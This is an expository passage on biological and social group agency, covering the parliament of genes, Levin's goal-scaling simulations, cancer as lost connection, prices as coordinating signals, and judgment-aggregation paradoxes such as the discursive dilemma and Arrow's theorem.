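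Yet biologists predict animal behaviour very successfully by assuming that each animal acts as if to maximise its own reproduction. The biologist Egbert Leigh suggested why selfish genes don't ruin these predictions. A selfish gene harms most of the other genes in the body, so selection favours any of them that can suppress it. These other genes are the "commonwealth", a large majority in what Leigh called the "parliament of genes". Unlike real legislators, they have no aims, but they share a stake in suppressing selfish genes.

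Scott and West (2019) tested the idea with a mathematical model in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. In the model, a selfish gene distorts some trait of its bearer, such as the proportion of sons among the bearer's offspring. The distortion reduces the bearer's number of offspring by a fraction *c*, but a bearer with one copy of the gene passes it to (1 + *t*)/2 of the remaining offspring instead of the usual half. If nothing opposes it, the selfish gene spreads when *t*(1 − *c*) is greater than *c*, meaning that it gains more from biased inheritance than it loses through the bearer's reduced fertility.

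A second gene can suppress the first, but it reduces its bearer's fitness by *s*. This suppressor spreads if *s* is less than *c*. A stronger distortion does more damage, which raises *c* but not *s*, so suppressors spread against strong selfish genes but not weak ones. Scott and West also found that selection often favours stronger distortion by selfish genes, which makes suppression more likely.

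The more silencing a selfish gene reduces an organism's fitness, the more harm the gene can do without being suppressed. In one of their numerical examples *s* is 0.15, so a selfish gene could reduce its bearer's offspring by up to 15 per cent without provoking suppression. They argue that silencing probably reduces fitness much less than this in reality. A suppressor must also arise by mutation before it can spread. *Ancient gene drives* describes selfish genes that have persisted in natural populations, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years, without taking over or disappearing.

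### When conflict arises in the major transitions

Bourke distinguishes potential conflict, in which members' genetic interests favor different outcomes, from actual conflict, such as fighting or egg-eating. He asks when each kind of conflict arose in the two major transitions that united relatives, from single cells to many-celled organisms and from solitary insects to colonies with a permanent worker caste.

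The cells of the first many-celled organisms did not conflict, because they were clones and there were too few of them for mutations to matter. Bourke adds that this was possible only because earlier transitions had brought conflicts between genes under control. Conflict between cells came later, when larger bodies accumulated mutations, some of which cause cancer.

Insect colonies had potential conflict from the start. Bourke considers three decisions that a young female faced in the families from which colonies evolved.

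- She could stay to rear siblings or leave to have offspring. If her mother had mated with only one male, her relatedness to both was 0.5 on average, and the other workers were in the same position. Here there was no conflict.
- As a larva, she could develop into a worker or a queen. If she became a worker, a sister could become a queen in her place and produce nieces and nephews, to whom she was less closely related than to her own offspring. The adults of the colony had no such reason to prefer her as a queen, so conflict was possible.
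- As an adult, she could give up or keep the ability to mate and replace the queen. Replacing the queen would exchange siblings for offspring, both related to her by 0.5. But the old queen would get grandchildren instead of offspring, and the other workers would get nieces and nephews instead of siblings.

The biologist Jacobus Boomsma emphasises the first decision. In a 2022 book he argued that conflict had very little to do with the origin of either transition, because workers evolved only in closed families, each founded by one pair that had paired for life. No worker in such a family could have mated with an outsider and taken over. Bourke replies that biologists have not established that the families were closed. In many living species without distinct worker and queen castes, daughters mate with outsiders and replace the queen. The dispute is partly about ancestors that nobody can observe,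 and it doesn't affect the evidence that conflict persists in colonies today.

### Organisms for part of the time

Queller and Strassmann's chart gives each group one position, but the slime mould's position on it changes whenever the mould runs out of food. In *Contextual organismality*, Díaz-Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues (2016) argue that biologists should therefore ask under what circumstances a group acts as an organism. When a honeybee colony divides, its young queens fight to the death. Once only one remains, the group has little conflict and much cooperation. Relations between species can change just as much. Adult hawkmoths pollinate jimsonweed and can double the fruit and seed it produces, but their caterpillars eat its leaves.

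Díaz-Muñoz and colleagues largely keep the two axes but want to add time to them. They accept that the most tightly integrated organisms vary little with circumstances. Their proposal affects the bee colony's claim to be an organism, because calm for most of the year is little evidence of what happens when the colony has no queen. An animal has no comparable stage at which its cells compete over which of them will reproduce.

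### Is human society becoming an organism?

In *Human societal development*, Yohay Carmel asks whether human society is undergoing the kind of transition that produced animals and insect colonies. He measures three things over about the past 12,000 years: the size of the largest society, the number of occupations in it, and whether its members could survive entirely outside it.

All three changed greatly. People once lived in bands of about 25 to 40, and several bands made up a tribe. The Mesopotamian city of Uruk had about 40,000 inhabitants at its peak, and China passed a billion in 1982. The number of occupations rose from between two and four in the Old Stone Age to more than ten in the first cities, and a current American list has 5,412. Carmel judges that members of city-states and later states have been almost completely unable to live apart from society, though he admits that there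 is too little data to quantify this for the distant past. He concludes that a transition is under way, but offers this as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

The size series makes the trend look smoother than it was, because Carmel records each new peak and leaves out declines. It includes the first Persian Empire as the first state with more than ten million people, but omits its conquest by Alexander the Great. The more serious problem for Queller and Strassmann's definition is that none of the three measures tracks conflict. Specialisation is evidence of cooperation, so the figures suggest only that humanity has moved a long way along the cooperation axis.

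Depending on others does not rule out conflict with them either. Someone in a city cannot live without farmers, but can still get rich by cheating them. Everybody loses if society collapses, but short of that, one person's gain is often another's loss. A worker bee has hardly any way to pass on her genes except through her colony's success, whereas people have children of their own and can move to another country. Carmel himself mentions the objections that people are selfish and competitive and divide their loyalties among many groups.

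The two axes also give an awkward result when applied to people. A dictatorship that imprisons its opponents and forces everyone else to work might show less open conflict than a democracy, and so count as more of an organism. This is because a measure of visible conflict does not distinguish agreement from successful coercion. University of Sussex's *Conflict resolution*, a page on social insects, calls workers "to some degree oppressed", though it adds that they gain by rearing their siblings. Failing to detect coercion matters a great deal for people but hardly at all for bees, which in Okasha's view have no wishes to frustrate.

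### Is low conflict enough for a goal?

Strassmann and Queller contrast an organism's "complexity of purpose" with the cross-purposes of a flock of birds, whose members compete for food and hide behind each other from predators. But they say "purpose" is a metaphor. They mean that natural selection has shaped the parts as if for one end, which does not imply that the whole has a goal.

The clone of aphids shows that low conflict is not enough to make a population an organism. Its members' genetic interests agree more closely than those of honeybees, but the clone as a whole does not regulate anything. A honeybee colony regulates how many of its bees collect and unload nectar, and no bee needs to know how much nectar the whole colony has. When the colony needs nectar, the bees that unload returning foragers crowd near the entrance and unload each forager quickly. She responds by dancing more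 vigorously, which sends out more foragers. If so much nectar is coming in that she has to wait, she performs a different dance, which recruits more bees to unload.

Colonies also regulate other things. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler, who first called insect colonies superorganisms, described this as "social homeostasis". Sgolastra (2025), in *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms*, gives the example of social fever, in which honeybees heat the nest to fight heat-sensitive pathogens. In some *Pheidole* ants, soldiers give off a chemical that stops larvae from becoming soldiers. If soldiers die, there is less of the chemical, so more larvae become soldiers and the proportion of soldiers recovers over a few generations of workers.

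These colonies have goals in the control engineer's sense, but biologists disagree about what controls them. The usual view is that order emerges from local interactions, as in Imeri's account of body temperature, where no part stores the figure 37 °C. Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno (2019), in *Revising the Superorganism*, argue that in honeybees a higher level of organisation also regulates these interactions. If they are right, there is a stronger case that the colony has a goal of its own. On either view, the goal depends on the feedback, not just on the absence of conflict. Low conflict helps because natural selection can then improve the feedback without favouring members that sabotage it.

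A colony can evolve adaptations as a whole even if its members are in conflict over some things. Honeybees, for example, regulate their food supply even though they eat one another's eggs. Bourke points out that a colony, unlike a clone of cells, has no single measure of genetic success for selection to maximise. The queen and the workers each have their own, and adaptations of the whole colony can evolve wherever these agree. Members of a colony can therefore work towards the same goal in managing food while still being in conflict over whose sons to rear.

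A group can look harmonious and still contain conflict. Before a stingless-bee queen lays an egg, workers crowd round the cell, dart in and out and fill it with food. This looks like a precise joint routine, but Strassmann and Queller suspect that it is partly a contest over who will lay the egg. A mature leafcutter ant colony can have millions of workers but only one queen, and when she dies, the fungus gardens fail and the colony dies too. A spare queen could prevent this, but Strassmann and Queller suggest that colonies do without one because rival queens might fight.

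## The view that goals grow in scale as parts become connected

When a salamander loses a leg, the cells at the stump regrow it and stop when it is complete, wherever along the leg the cut was made. Low conflict among the cells may make this possible, but it doesn't explain how they stop at the right length, since no single cell has the length of a leg as its setpoint. Levin's explanation is that cells that exchange signals can pursue goals too large for any one of them.

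### The cognitive light cone

Levin defines a self by the largest goal it can pursue. He calls the extent of that goal in space and time the self's cognitive light cone, after the light cone in physics, which contains the events that a given event could affect. A single cell regulates little more than its own acidity and food supply. A person can work towards a planet-wide goal that will be reached only after their death.

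The cone measures the scale of a system's goals. A distant galaxy lies outside an astronomer's cone because the astronomer can see it but cannot try to change it. Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026) say in *From Cancer to AI Alignment* that the reach of a system's sensors does not count, although Levin's 2019 definition also referred to what a system can measure and model. Levin calls the measure "semi-quantitative" and gives no rule for weighing size in space against length in time. The cone's size also reveals little about ability, since the thermostat of an aircraft hangar regulates far more space than a mouse does. Lyons and colleagues also compare agents by the kind of problem they deal with and how well they solve it.

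On this account, connecting parts enlarges the cone. Most cells in a body have gap junctions, channels that join the insides of neighbouring cells and let electric current and small molecules through. A cell can't distinguish molecules that arrive this way from its own, so it reacts to its neighbour's trouble as it would to its own. Levin thinks this is how cells can cooperate without altruism. Each cell still responds only to its own state, but that state now depends on the cells around it. In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin (2023) gives the example of a rat that learns to press a lever for food. Skin cells on the paw touch the lever, and cells in the gut absorb the food. No single cell has both experiences, so the memory that links them belongs to the whole rat.

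Levin's evidence comes largely from bodies that reach a normal form in an abnormal way. When experimenters put a tadpole's eyes and jaws in the wrong places, the organs move along unusual paths and stop once they have formed a largely normal frog's face. A developing kidney tubule normally has about ten cells around its circumference. When experimenters make the cells enormous, a single cell bends around itself to form a tube of the same diameter.

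These cases do not show that anything inside the body represents the endpoint, as Okasha's test requires. Experiments on flatworms come closer. A pattern of voltages across the worm's tissues affects how many heads it regrows, and Levin's laboratory has produced two-headed worms by altering the pattern without editing any genes. If experimenters cut these worms again, the pieces regrow two heads. The voltage pattern could therefore represent the endpoint, though so far only the number and position of heads, not the whole body plan.

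### The three-stripe simulation

In *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023) used a computer simulation to study whether evolution could turn cells that only keep themselves alive into a tissue that builds a pattern. They used the French flag problem, in which a uniform sheet of cells has to divide itself into a blue, a white and a red stripe. The biologist Lewis Wolpert devised the problem as a simple model of how cells in an embryo come to differ according to their position.

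A cell's colour depends on its level of morphogen, a chemical whose concentration determines what a cell becomes. A cell with up to 5 units is red, one with 5 to 10 is white, and one with more than 10 is blue. All the cells start blue, with 70 units of energy. Each loses 0.8 units of energy at every step, so a cell that received no energy would die before step 90. A cell loses another 0.25 units each time it changes colour.

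The same small neural network controls every cell and has 11 inputs. Seven describe the cell itself: its morphogen level, and its energy, stress and colour both now and one step earlier. Three describe its surroundings: how closely its neighbours resemble it, the size of the connected patch of cells that share its colour, and the percentage by which that patch differs from the correct size for a stripe. The last input is a constant. The network's four outputs determine how much the cell releases of the morphogen, a stress chemical and a chemical that reduces stress, and how far its gap junctions open. The name "stress" implies no function at the start. The chemical has no effect on colour, and the networks may or may not evolve to use it.

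Selection acted on whole tissues. In each of 250 generations, the program grew 350 tissues for 100 steps and scored each by the percentage of its cells that had the right colour. It then mutated the higher-scoring networks to produce the next generation.

In the tissue that Pio-Lopez and colleagues describe in most detail, stress rose at about step 55 and fell again as the stripes took shape. By step 90 the tissue matched the target by 95.1 per cent, with four cells wrong, which implies a grid of 81 cells. Over 20 runs the figure was 94.4 per cent. The wording is ambiguous, but this must be the average match rather than the proportion of runs that succeeded, because no number of successes out of 20 gives 94.4 per cent.

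The researchers then damaged the tissue by turning two columns of the red stripe white at step 110, when the tissue was already older than any had been during evolution. It corrected the red stripe within ten steps, though a few blue cells appeared in the white stripe, and by step 200 the match had returned to 95.1 per cent. When they turned the entire red stripe white, the tissue died. Selection had never rewarded repair, so the ability to repair small injuries came with the ability to build the pattern.

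They also ran tissues for 1,000 steps. The same tissue ended with a match of 96.3 per cent, though the average over 20 runs was 87.7 per cent, with a wide spread. In that tissue's run, the pattern drifted away from the target at steps 285, 322, 395 and 896 with no outside disturbance. Each time, stress rose and the tissue corrected itself.

This late remodelling suggested that living tissue might also change long after it seems finished. To test this, the team cut pieces from flatworms and treated them for three days with a drug that stops the head from regrowing. Biologists had assumed that these headless worms were in their final form. The team followed 181 of them until death, and 22 per cent changed shape more than four weeks after the cut. A few began to grow heads as late as week 18. Of the worms that changed, 61 per cent regained a normal body with one head, and some of the others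 grew a head at the wrong end.

The worms resemble the simulation only loosely. In both cases a long quiet period ended in sudden change, but the researchers did not measure any stress signal in the worms. If a normal body was the worms' goal, only about 13 per cent of them reached it, and 78 per cent stayed headless until they died.

The importance of the stress signal is uncertain even in the simulation. The researchers picked their main example because stress worked as a signal in that tissue. When they removed the signal, the cells of the red stripe died at step 99, and the average match over 20 runs was only 67.3 per cent. But of ten evolved tissues that scored above 90 per cent, this was the only one that died without the signal, and three of the ten did better without it. When the target changed at step 60, the example tissue matched it by 89.2 per cent, compared with 73 per cent on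 average for the other nine, but this result comes from only one tissue.

### Sharing stress

A second model focuses on the stress signal. Suppose cells that are already in the right places block the path of a misplaced cell. They have no reason to move, but if the misplaced cell leaks a stress chemical, its neighbours become stressed too and start to move, which lets it through. Shreesha and Levin (2024), in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, simulated a version of this with a grid of black and white cells that had to form a smiling face.

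In the model, a cell is stressed if its colour is wrong for its position, and stressed cells move by swapping places with other cells. The experiment compared three populations over 1,000 generations of simulated evolution. In the first, stressed cells could share their stress, which made any satisfied cell in the way open a temporary passage. In the second, cells could move but got stuck when they met a satisfied cell. In the third, cells could not move, so the picture could improve only by mutation.

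The model shows a clear benefit from sharing stress on small grids, but not yet on large ones. On a 20 by 20 grid, the population that shared stress formed the complete face in about 100 generations. On a 30 by 30 grid, it took about 400 generations, while by generation 1,000 the immobile population had reached a score of 0.975 out of 1 and the population that moved without sharing stress had reached only 0.91. On a 50 by 50 grid, no population formed the complete face within 1,000 generations. The sharing population fell behind the immobile one after about generation 400 and was only catching up at the end.

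Shreesha and Levin also measured how far away one cell could affect where another ended up. At the start of development, the distance was 30 cells with sharing and 5 without. Sharing extended the cells' influence, which is different from enlarging their goal. The researchers had chosen the face as the target in both cases.

### Shared stakes in the simulations

Neither model contains a real conflict of interest. In the three-stripe simulation, a cell's energy supply depends on how close its stripe is to the target, so no cell can prosper for long while its stripe fails. The programmers therefore gave the cells shared stakes from the beginning. Two other features of the design also align the cells' interests. All the cells in a tissue run the same network, which makes them clones, and selection acts on the tissue as a whole, so a network that made cells exploit each other would score lower.

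The simulation shows that cells with shared stakes can evolve a way to coordinate without being told which colour each should be, but not that signals can unite cells whose interests conflict. To test that, researchers could put two different networks in the same tissue, let cells take energy from their neighbours, and let the more successful network spread from cell to cell. A cell that ignored its neighbours' stress, or exaggerated its own, might do very well unless something restrained it, as policing restrains worker bees. If stress signals evolved anyway, Levin's account would have much stronger support.

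Pio-Lopez and colleagues say openly that they wanted an explicitly global reward, and they asked whether it could guide cells without anybody specifying each cell's final state. Even the claim that no cell represents the goal needs qualifying, because one of the 11 inputs gives each cell the error in the size of its patch. The cell has no information about the order of the stripes, but it has a measure of how far part of the pattern is from being right. A real cell would need some way of obtaining that measure.

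The cells in Shreesha and Levin's model do not compete for anything. A satisfied cell that opens a passage keeps its place and loses nothing, and the program gives it no option to refuse. Cooperation is harder to explain when it harms the cells that cooperate, as it does the slime mould cells that die in the stalk.

### Critics of biological agency

Some biologists object to describing cells and tissues as having goals at all. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne argue that the idea has no research programme. They mainly criticise biologists who hold that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain the agency of organisms, but they also criticise Levin.

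The critics argue that behaviour alone does not reveal a system's goal. Animals reliably die and stay near the ground, yet nobody thinks that these are their goals. The critics also dispute Levin's view that human purposes grew gradually out of simpler ones in cells. Birds descend from wingless dinosaurs, they reply, but saying that those dinosaurs could fly a little explains nothing about flight. They argue that saying a body has the goal of healing does not help anyone predict when a wound will fail to heal, whereas knowing the signals that control inflammation and cell division does. In their view, natural selection explains why bodies have such feedback and the study of mechanisms explains how it works, so describing the body as an agent adds nothing to the explanation.

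The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, replies that agency is a phenomenon to be explained, not a rival explanation. Ice really melts, even though we can also describe the melting molecule by molecule. Hunger evolved because it helps animals survive, but this does not tell us how a brain produces hunger or what a hungry fox will do when it sees a hare. Ball concedes that some advocates of agency have claimed too much. His reply defends the study of goals well but gives little help in deciding which things have them.

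Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a test for which things could have goals. A thing is a candidate if it could keep itself going and reproduce after being moved to a random spot in its normal surroundings. Many cells pass, as do most organisms and many insect colonies. Tissues and organs mostly fail, because a graft dies unless a surgeon or the body connects it to a blood supply. By this test, the goal of regrowing a leg would belong to the salamander and not to the tissue of the stump. That would correct Levin's talk of goals at every level but leave his main claim intact, since the salamander is still made of cells that lack the goal.

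DiFrisco and Gawne also say that a goal can explain something only if it corresponds to a detectable feature of the system other than the outcome. Levin may be able to meet this condition with the flatworm's voltage pattern, because experimenters can measure the pattern before a head grows and can change the outcome by changing it. The critics could answer that the pattern is an ordinary mechanism and need not be called a goal. The two sides would then agree about what the cells do and disagree only about whether to call it pursuing a goal.

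### Two explanations of cancer

The usual explanation of cancer is natural selection among the cells of a body. Cells acquire mutations as they divide, and a cell whose mutations make it multiply faster leaves more descendants, even if they eventually kill the body and themselves with it. On Levin's explanation, a cell becomes cancerous when it loses its connection to the tissue around it. It then stops responding to body-wide setpoints and returns to a single-celled organism's goals of feeding, moving and dividing. Lyons and colleagues write that cancer cells are no more selfish than normal ones and "just have smaller selves".

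The explanations are partly compatible, because a mutation can break the connection and selection can then favour the disconnected cell. But they lead to different predictions.

| | Selection among cells | Loss of connection |
|---|---|---|
| How cancer starts | With a heritable change in one cell, which its descendants share | With a break in signalling, which need not involve a mutation |
| Effect of restoring normal signals | Little lasting benefit while the harmful mutations remain | Cells should behave normally again despite their mutations |
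| Effect of a drug that kills most of the tumour | Resistant cells should survive and take over | No particular prediction |

Drug resistance is strong evidence for selection. The drug imatinib controls chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, in most patients. In some of them the cancer returns because cells with a mutation that stops the drug from binding have multiplied. Inherited mutations also contribute to cancer, as people born with a faulty copy of the gene BRCA1 have a much higher risk of breast and ovarian cancer.

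Yet mutation and selection do not always produce cancer. In 2015 Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues examined normal skin from people's eyelids and found that roughly a quarter of the cells carried cancer-related mutations that selection had favoured, though the skin still functioned. In 1975 Beatrice Mintz and Karl Illmensee injected cells from a mouse tumour into early mouse embryos, and some of the embryos grew into healthy mice with normal tissues descended from the tumour. This shows that surroundings can make malignant cells behave normally, but the result may not extend to most cancers because this was an unusual tumour of embryonic cells.

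Frogs provide the most direct evidence for Levin's explanation. Levin describes tadpoles in which normal pigment cells turned into something like melanoma, a skin cancer. Chance determined which tadpoles this happened to, but within any one tadpole either all the pigment cells changed or none did. Selection would instead produce a change that began in one cell and spread through its descendants. Lyons and colleagues also cite evidence that physical barriers between cells can promote tumours without an earlier genetic change.

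They also cite a 2013 experiment in which Brook Chernet and Levin gave frog embryos cancer-causing genes and saw tumour-like growths with abnormal voltages. Adding ion channels that restored a normal voltage made the growths significantly less common. This fits the prediction that normal signals can restrain cells with harmful genes. However, Chernet and Levin traced the effect to a transporter that brings butyrate into the cell, where it can change which genes are active. That could happen within each cell separately, so the experiment is better evidence that voltage matters than that the cells had regained a body-wide goal.

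Some cancers are a problem for the theory because their cells are well connected. In glioblastoma, a brain cancer, many tumour cells are connected by long, thin tubes with gap junctions, and these cells survive radiotherapy better than the others. By Levin's definition, such a tumour might count as a larger self whose goals conflict with the patient's. Overall, the evidence suggests that signals from healthy tissue hold back many cells that carry dangerous mutations, and that selection explains why the cells that escape spread and resist treatment.

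### Prices as a coordinating signal

Lyons and Levin (2024) argue in *Cognitive Glues Are Shared Models of Relative Scarcities* that prices join the parts of an economy into a larger intelligence, as electrical signals do in a body. They call any such signal a "cognitive glue" and treat the price system as a model for all the others.

Lyons and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who finds that a loaf of bread has gone mouldy and buys another. The purchase raises the price very slightly, so other shoppers buy a little less, which leaves bread for the person who needed it. The other shoppers know only that bread costs more, not that a loaf went mouldy, just as a cell detects stress without detecting its source.

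The paper also applies its comparison with cancer to economics. A factory that pollutes a river imposes a cost on others without their agreement, which economists call an externality. The paper likens the factory to a cell that has lost its connection to other cells, because the factory does not pay for the damage. In this comparison, a tax on pollution restores the connection by making the factory pay.

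But the tax does more than inform the factory's owners. They may already know exactly what their waste does downstream and carry on because other people bear the loss. The tax works by making them bear some of that loss. Likewise, the bread shoppers buy less because they would have to pay more. A notice about a stranger's mouldy loaf would hardly have the same effect. Prices coordinate people by giving them a stake in each other's shortages, much as the energy supply in the three-stripe simulation gave each cell a stake in its stripe.

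This coordination may still not amount to a goal. In a recorded conversation, *economics deep learning and basal cognition*, Lyons said that people who share the same model of the world end up acting as if they were all following one governor's commands. But it is unclear what this governor would command. Lyons and colleagues accept that the economy "has no single static form that it regulates toward" and that its setpoints change with supply and demand. They compare this to allostasis, in which a body changes its setpoints to suit the circumstances, as in a fever. But a fever plausibly helps the body survive, and they identify no comparable purpose for the changes in an economy's setpoints.

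A salamander and an economy respond differently to disturbance. A salamander that loses a leg regrows the same kind of leg. If people lose their taste for beef, cattle farms close, the land goes to other uses, and the economy does not tend to return to its old pattern. Lyons and colleagues point out that prices can also shape physical things, as when a tax on windows led people to build houses with few of them. However, nobody had the goal of making the rooms dark.

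The idea that prices coordinate people who know little about each other goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* summarises his view that coordinating the plans of strangers is the fundamental economic problem. He thought a market could solve this problem without gaining a purpose of its own, since it serves the many separate aims of the people in it, whereas an organisation such as a firm has its own ranking of aims.

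Prices are therefore better understood as a way to pursue goals than as a source of them. If a government wants to cut carbon emissions, it can tax them, and firms and households will look for the cheapest ways to cut without anyone planning the details. But firms and households would respond just as readily to a subsidy for coal, so prices can serve a common goal only once somebody has chosen it.

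## The view that rules of decision can give a divided group coherent aims

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that people who disagree about which common goal to choose can still form an agent with coherent aims if they have a suitable aggregation rule, a procedure that turns the members' judgements or preferences into those of the group. Majority voting, the obvious candidate, can give the group inconsistent judgements or preferences even when each member's are consistent.

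### What a group needs in order to be an agent

A group agent, like any other agent, must represent its situation, have goals and act on them. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) adds that an agent must be able to pursue its goals in varied circumstances. Unlike a sunflower that turns with the sun, a robot that sets fallen bottles and glasses upright qualifies, because it adjusts its movements to the size, shape and position of each object.

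Pettit applies this test to people on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They share an aim and act together, but the way they are organised doesn't determine what they would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead. A church or a company has procedures for deciding how to pursue its purposes when the situation changes.

A honeybee colony also adjusts to its circumstances, but Pettit thinks human groups have to do it differently. Bees play their parts more or less mechanically, whereas people must knowingly go along with what the group requires of them, though not necessarily freely or gladly. Someone who takes a job to avoid starving can still be a member of a group agent.

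In Pettit's account, members go along with a voice that speaks for the group and settles what it believes and wants. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought this voice could belong to one person or to the majority. One person can easily give a group consistent views, but that person may then be the real agent, with many helpers. A majority responds to everyone's opinion, but Hobbes did not notice that the majority's opinions may be inconsistent with one another.

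### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a board of three has to decide whether to fund a project. The members agree that they should fund it if and only if it is both affordable and useful.

| | The project is affordable | It is useful | We should do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The board finds the project affordable and useful but decides against it. This can happen because each majority is a different pair of members. Ann and Ben think the project is affordable, Ann and Cara think it is useful, and only Ann thinks it is both.

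Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed it in courts, where three judges may have to decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and so whether the defendant is liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a more extreme case. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would agree if the danger were serious, the guard effective and the loss of pay bearable, but each doubts that a different one of these conditions is met. All three therefore vote against the sacrifice, although a majority believes each condition is met.

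The questions may come up at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that decides in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it wants a balanced budget, its earlier decisions commit it to the cuts, but a majority may well vote against them. Pettit, in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group that avows purposes will face the dilemma. It must make its views consistent as a group, because the consistency of each member is not enough.

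### The impossibility theorem

A different voting rule might seem to be the answer. List and Pettit proved that no rule can solve the problem while keeping three attractive features of majority voting. Their theorem covers groups of two or more who judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. It assumes that each member has a view on every question, never accepts both a proposition and its denial, and accepts whatever follows from their other views. The group's judgements must meet the same standards, and the rule must satisfy three conditions:

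- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every combination of rational judgements the members might hold.
- **Anonymity.** All members have equal weight, so it makes no difference who holds which views.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The board's case shows why no rule can do all this. Anonymity and systematicity together require the rule to treat any two propositions with the same number of supporters alike. "The project is affordable", "it is useful" and "it is not both" have two supporters each. If two supporters are enough, the board accepts all three and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, it rejects all three. But rejecting "it is not both" commits the board to accepting that the project is both affordable and useful, and it has rejected each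 of those claims.

The same argument works for larger groups. In any group with an odd number of members, some combination of views gives these three propositions equal support. A group with an even number can split equally on a single proposition, and under the rule it must then accept both the proposition and its denial, or neither.

### What each escape costs

A group can escape the theorem only by giving up one of its conditions. It could give up universal domain and rely on its members not to hold combinations of views that produce the paradox. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that the paradox disappears if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then always in the majority, so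 the group has that person's views. Our board cannot be lined up this way. Cara is alone on affordability, Ben on usefulness and Ann on the decision itself, so each would have to stand at an end of the line, and there are only two ends. A party whose members share an ideology might meet the condition, but no voting rule can ensure that it will.

A group that gives up anonymity can have a dictator, or let experts decide the questions they know about. Relying on experts can lead the group to approve a project that nobody in it wants. Suppose finance officers alone judge whether a project is affordable, and engineers alone judge whether it is useful. The group will approve the project if the finance officers think it affordable but useless and the engineers think it useful but unaffordable.

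Most practical solutions give up systematicity. Under a premise-based rule, the board votes only on whether the project is affordable and useful, and accepts the conclusion that follows. It then funds the project against the wishes of two of its three members. Under the same rule, the employees in List and Pettit's example would give up a pay rise that all of them wanted to keep. Under a conclusion-based rule, the board votes only on whether to do the project. It turns the project down but cannot give a reason, because one majority thinks the project affordable and a different majority thinks it useful. If a similar project comes up next year, the board will have no earlier findings to reason from.

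A group could also answer its questions one at a time and let earlier answers constrain later ones, as the political party would in September. The order of the questions then determines what the board believes.

| First two votes | Results | What the board must then conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable, useful | Yes, yes | We should do it |
| Affordable, do it | Yes, no | It is not useful |
| Useful, do it | Yes, no | It is not affordable |

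Pettit suggests a more flexible procedure, the straw vote. Members vote on each question as it arises and check the result against earlier votes. If the votes conflict, members identify the smallest inconsistent set and discuss which to drop. The board could drop any of its three majority views. The order of the questions then doesn't determine the answer, but neither does the rule, and the discussion may not produce one. If nobody will give way, Pettit says, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

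Finally, a group could accept having no view on some questions. If the board accepted only what all its members accept, it would never contradict itself, but it would have no opinion on any of the three questions. It would still have to do something about the project, because leaving it unfunded has the same effect as rejecting it.

None of these procedures makes the members agree. Those that resolve the board's contradiction get members to accept, as the group's view, something that most of them may reject. The resulting unity is also fairly modest, since it covers only the questions the group has considered. The philosopher Carol Rovane asks for more, holding that an agent is committed to consistency among all its beliefs, aims and choices.

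### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

A similar problem affects preferences. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) begins its comparison of the two problems with a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. He showed that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that always gives a result, treats voters equally, treats the options equally and responds properly when somebody changes their vote. Majority voting loses these advantages when there are three options.

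Suppose the board has money left over and could expand the business, repay its debt or pay a dividend.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Expand | Repay | Dividend |
| Ben | Repay | Dividend | Expand |
| Cara | Dividend | Expand | Repay |

Two of the three members prefer expanding to repaying, two prefer repaying to a dividend, and two prefer a dividend to expanding. Each member has a clear ranking, but the group's preferences form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. Whatever the board chooses, a majority would prefer something else. The person who sets the order of votes can also decide the outcome, because the option held back until the last round wins. For example, if the board first compares expanding with repaying, expanding wins but then loses to the dividend.

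The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not confined to majority voting. He considered every rule that turns the members' rankings of three or more options into a consistent ranking for the group. He showed that none can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
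- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No member is a dictator whose preferences the group always follows.

Real voting rules often break the third condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose five people each give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three of them rank the options A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with seven points to A's six and C's two. If C drops out, A beats B by three votes to two. The group has reversed its ranking of A and B although no member has changed their mind about either.

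Arrow's theorem resembles List and Pettit's, but neither follows simply from the other. Arrow requires only that there be no dictator, which is weaker than List and Pettit's requirement that everyone have equal weight. He also requires the group to respect unanimous preferences, a condition List and Pettit do not need. His independence condition is weaker than their systematicity condition, which requires the group to treat all propositions the same way.

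One can turn preferences into judgements by reading Ann's first choice as the judgement that expanding is better than repaying. Turning judgements into preferences is harder. One could treat each complete set of judgements as an option, but Ben's answers about the project show only which set he would rank first, not how he would rank the rest.

Cycles matter because a group that cannot achieve all its aims needs to rank them. Condorcet's paradox shows that voting might fail to rank Britain's inflation target against its other aims, even if every citizen ranked them clearly.

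### Moen's objection from strategic voting

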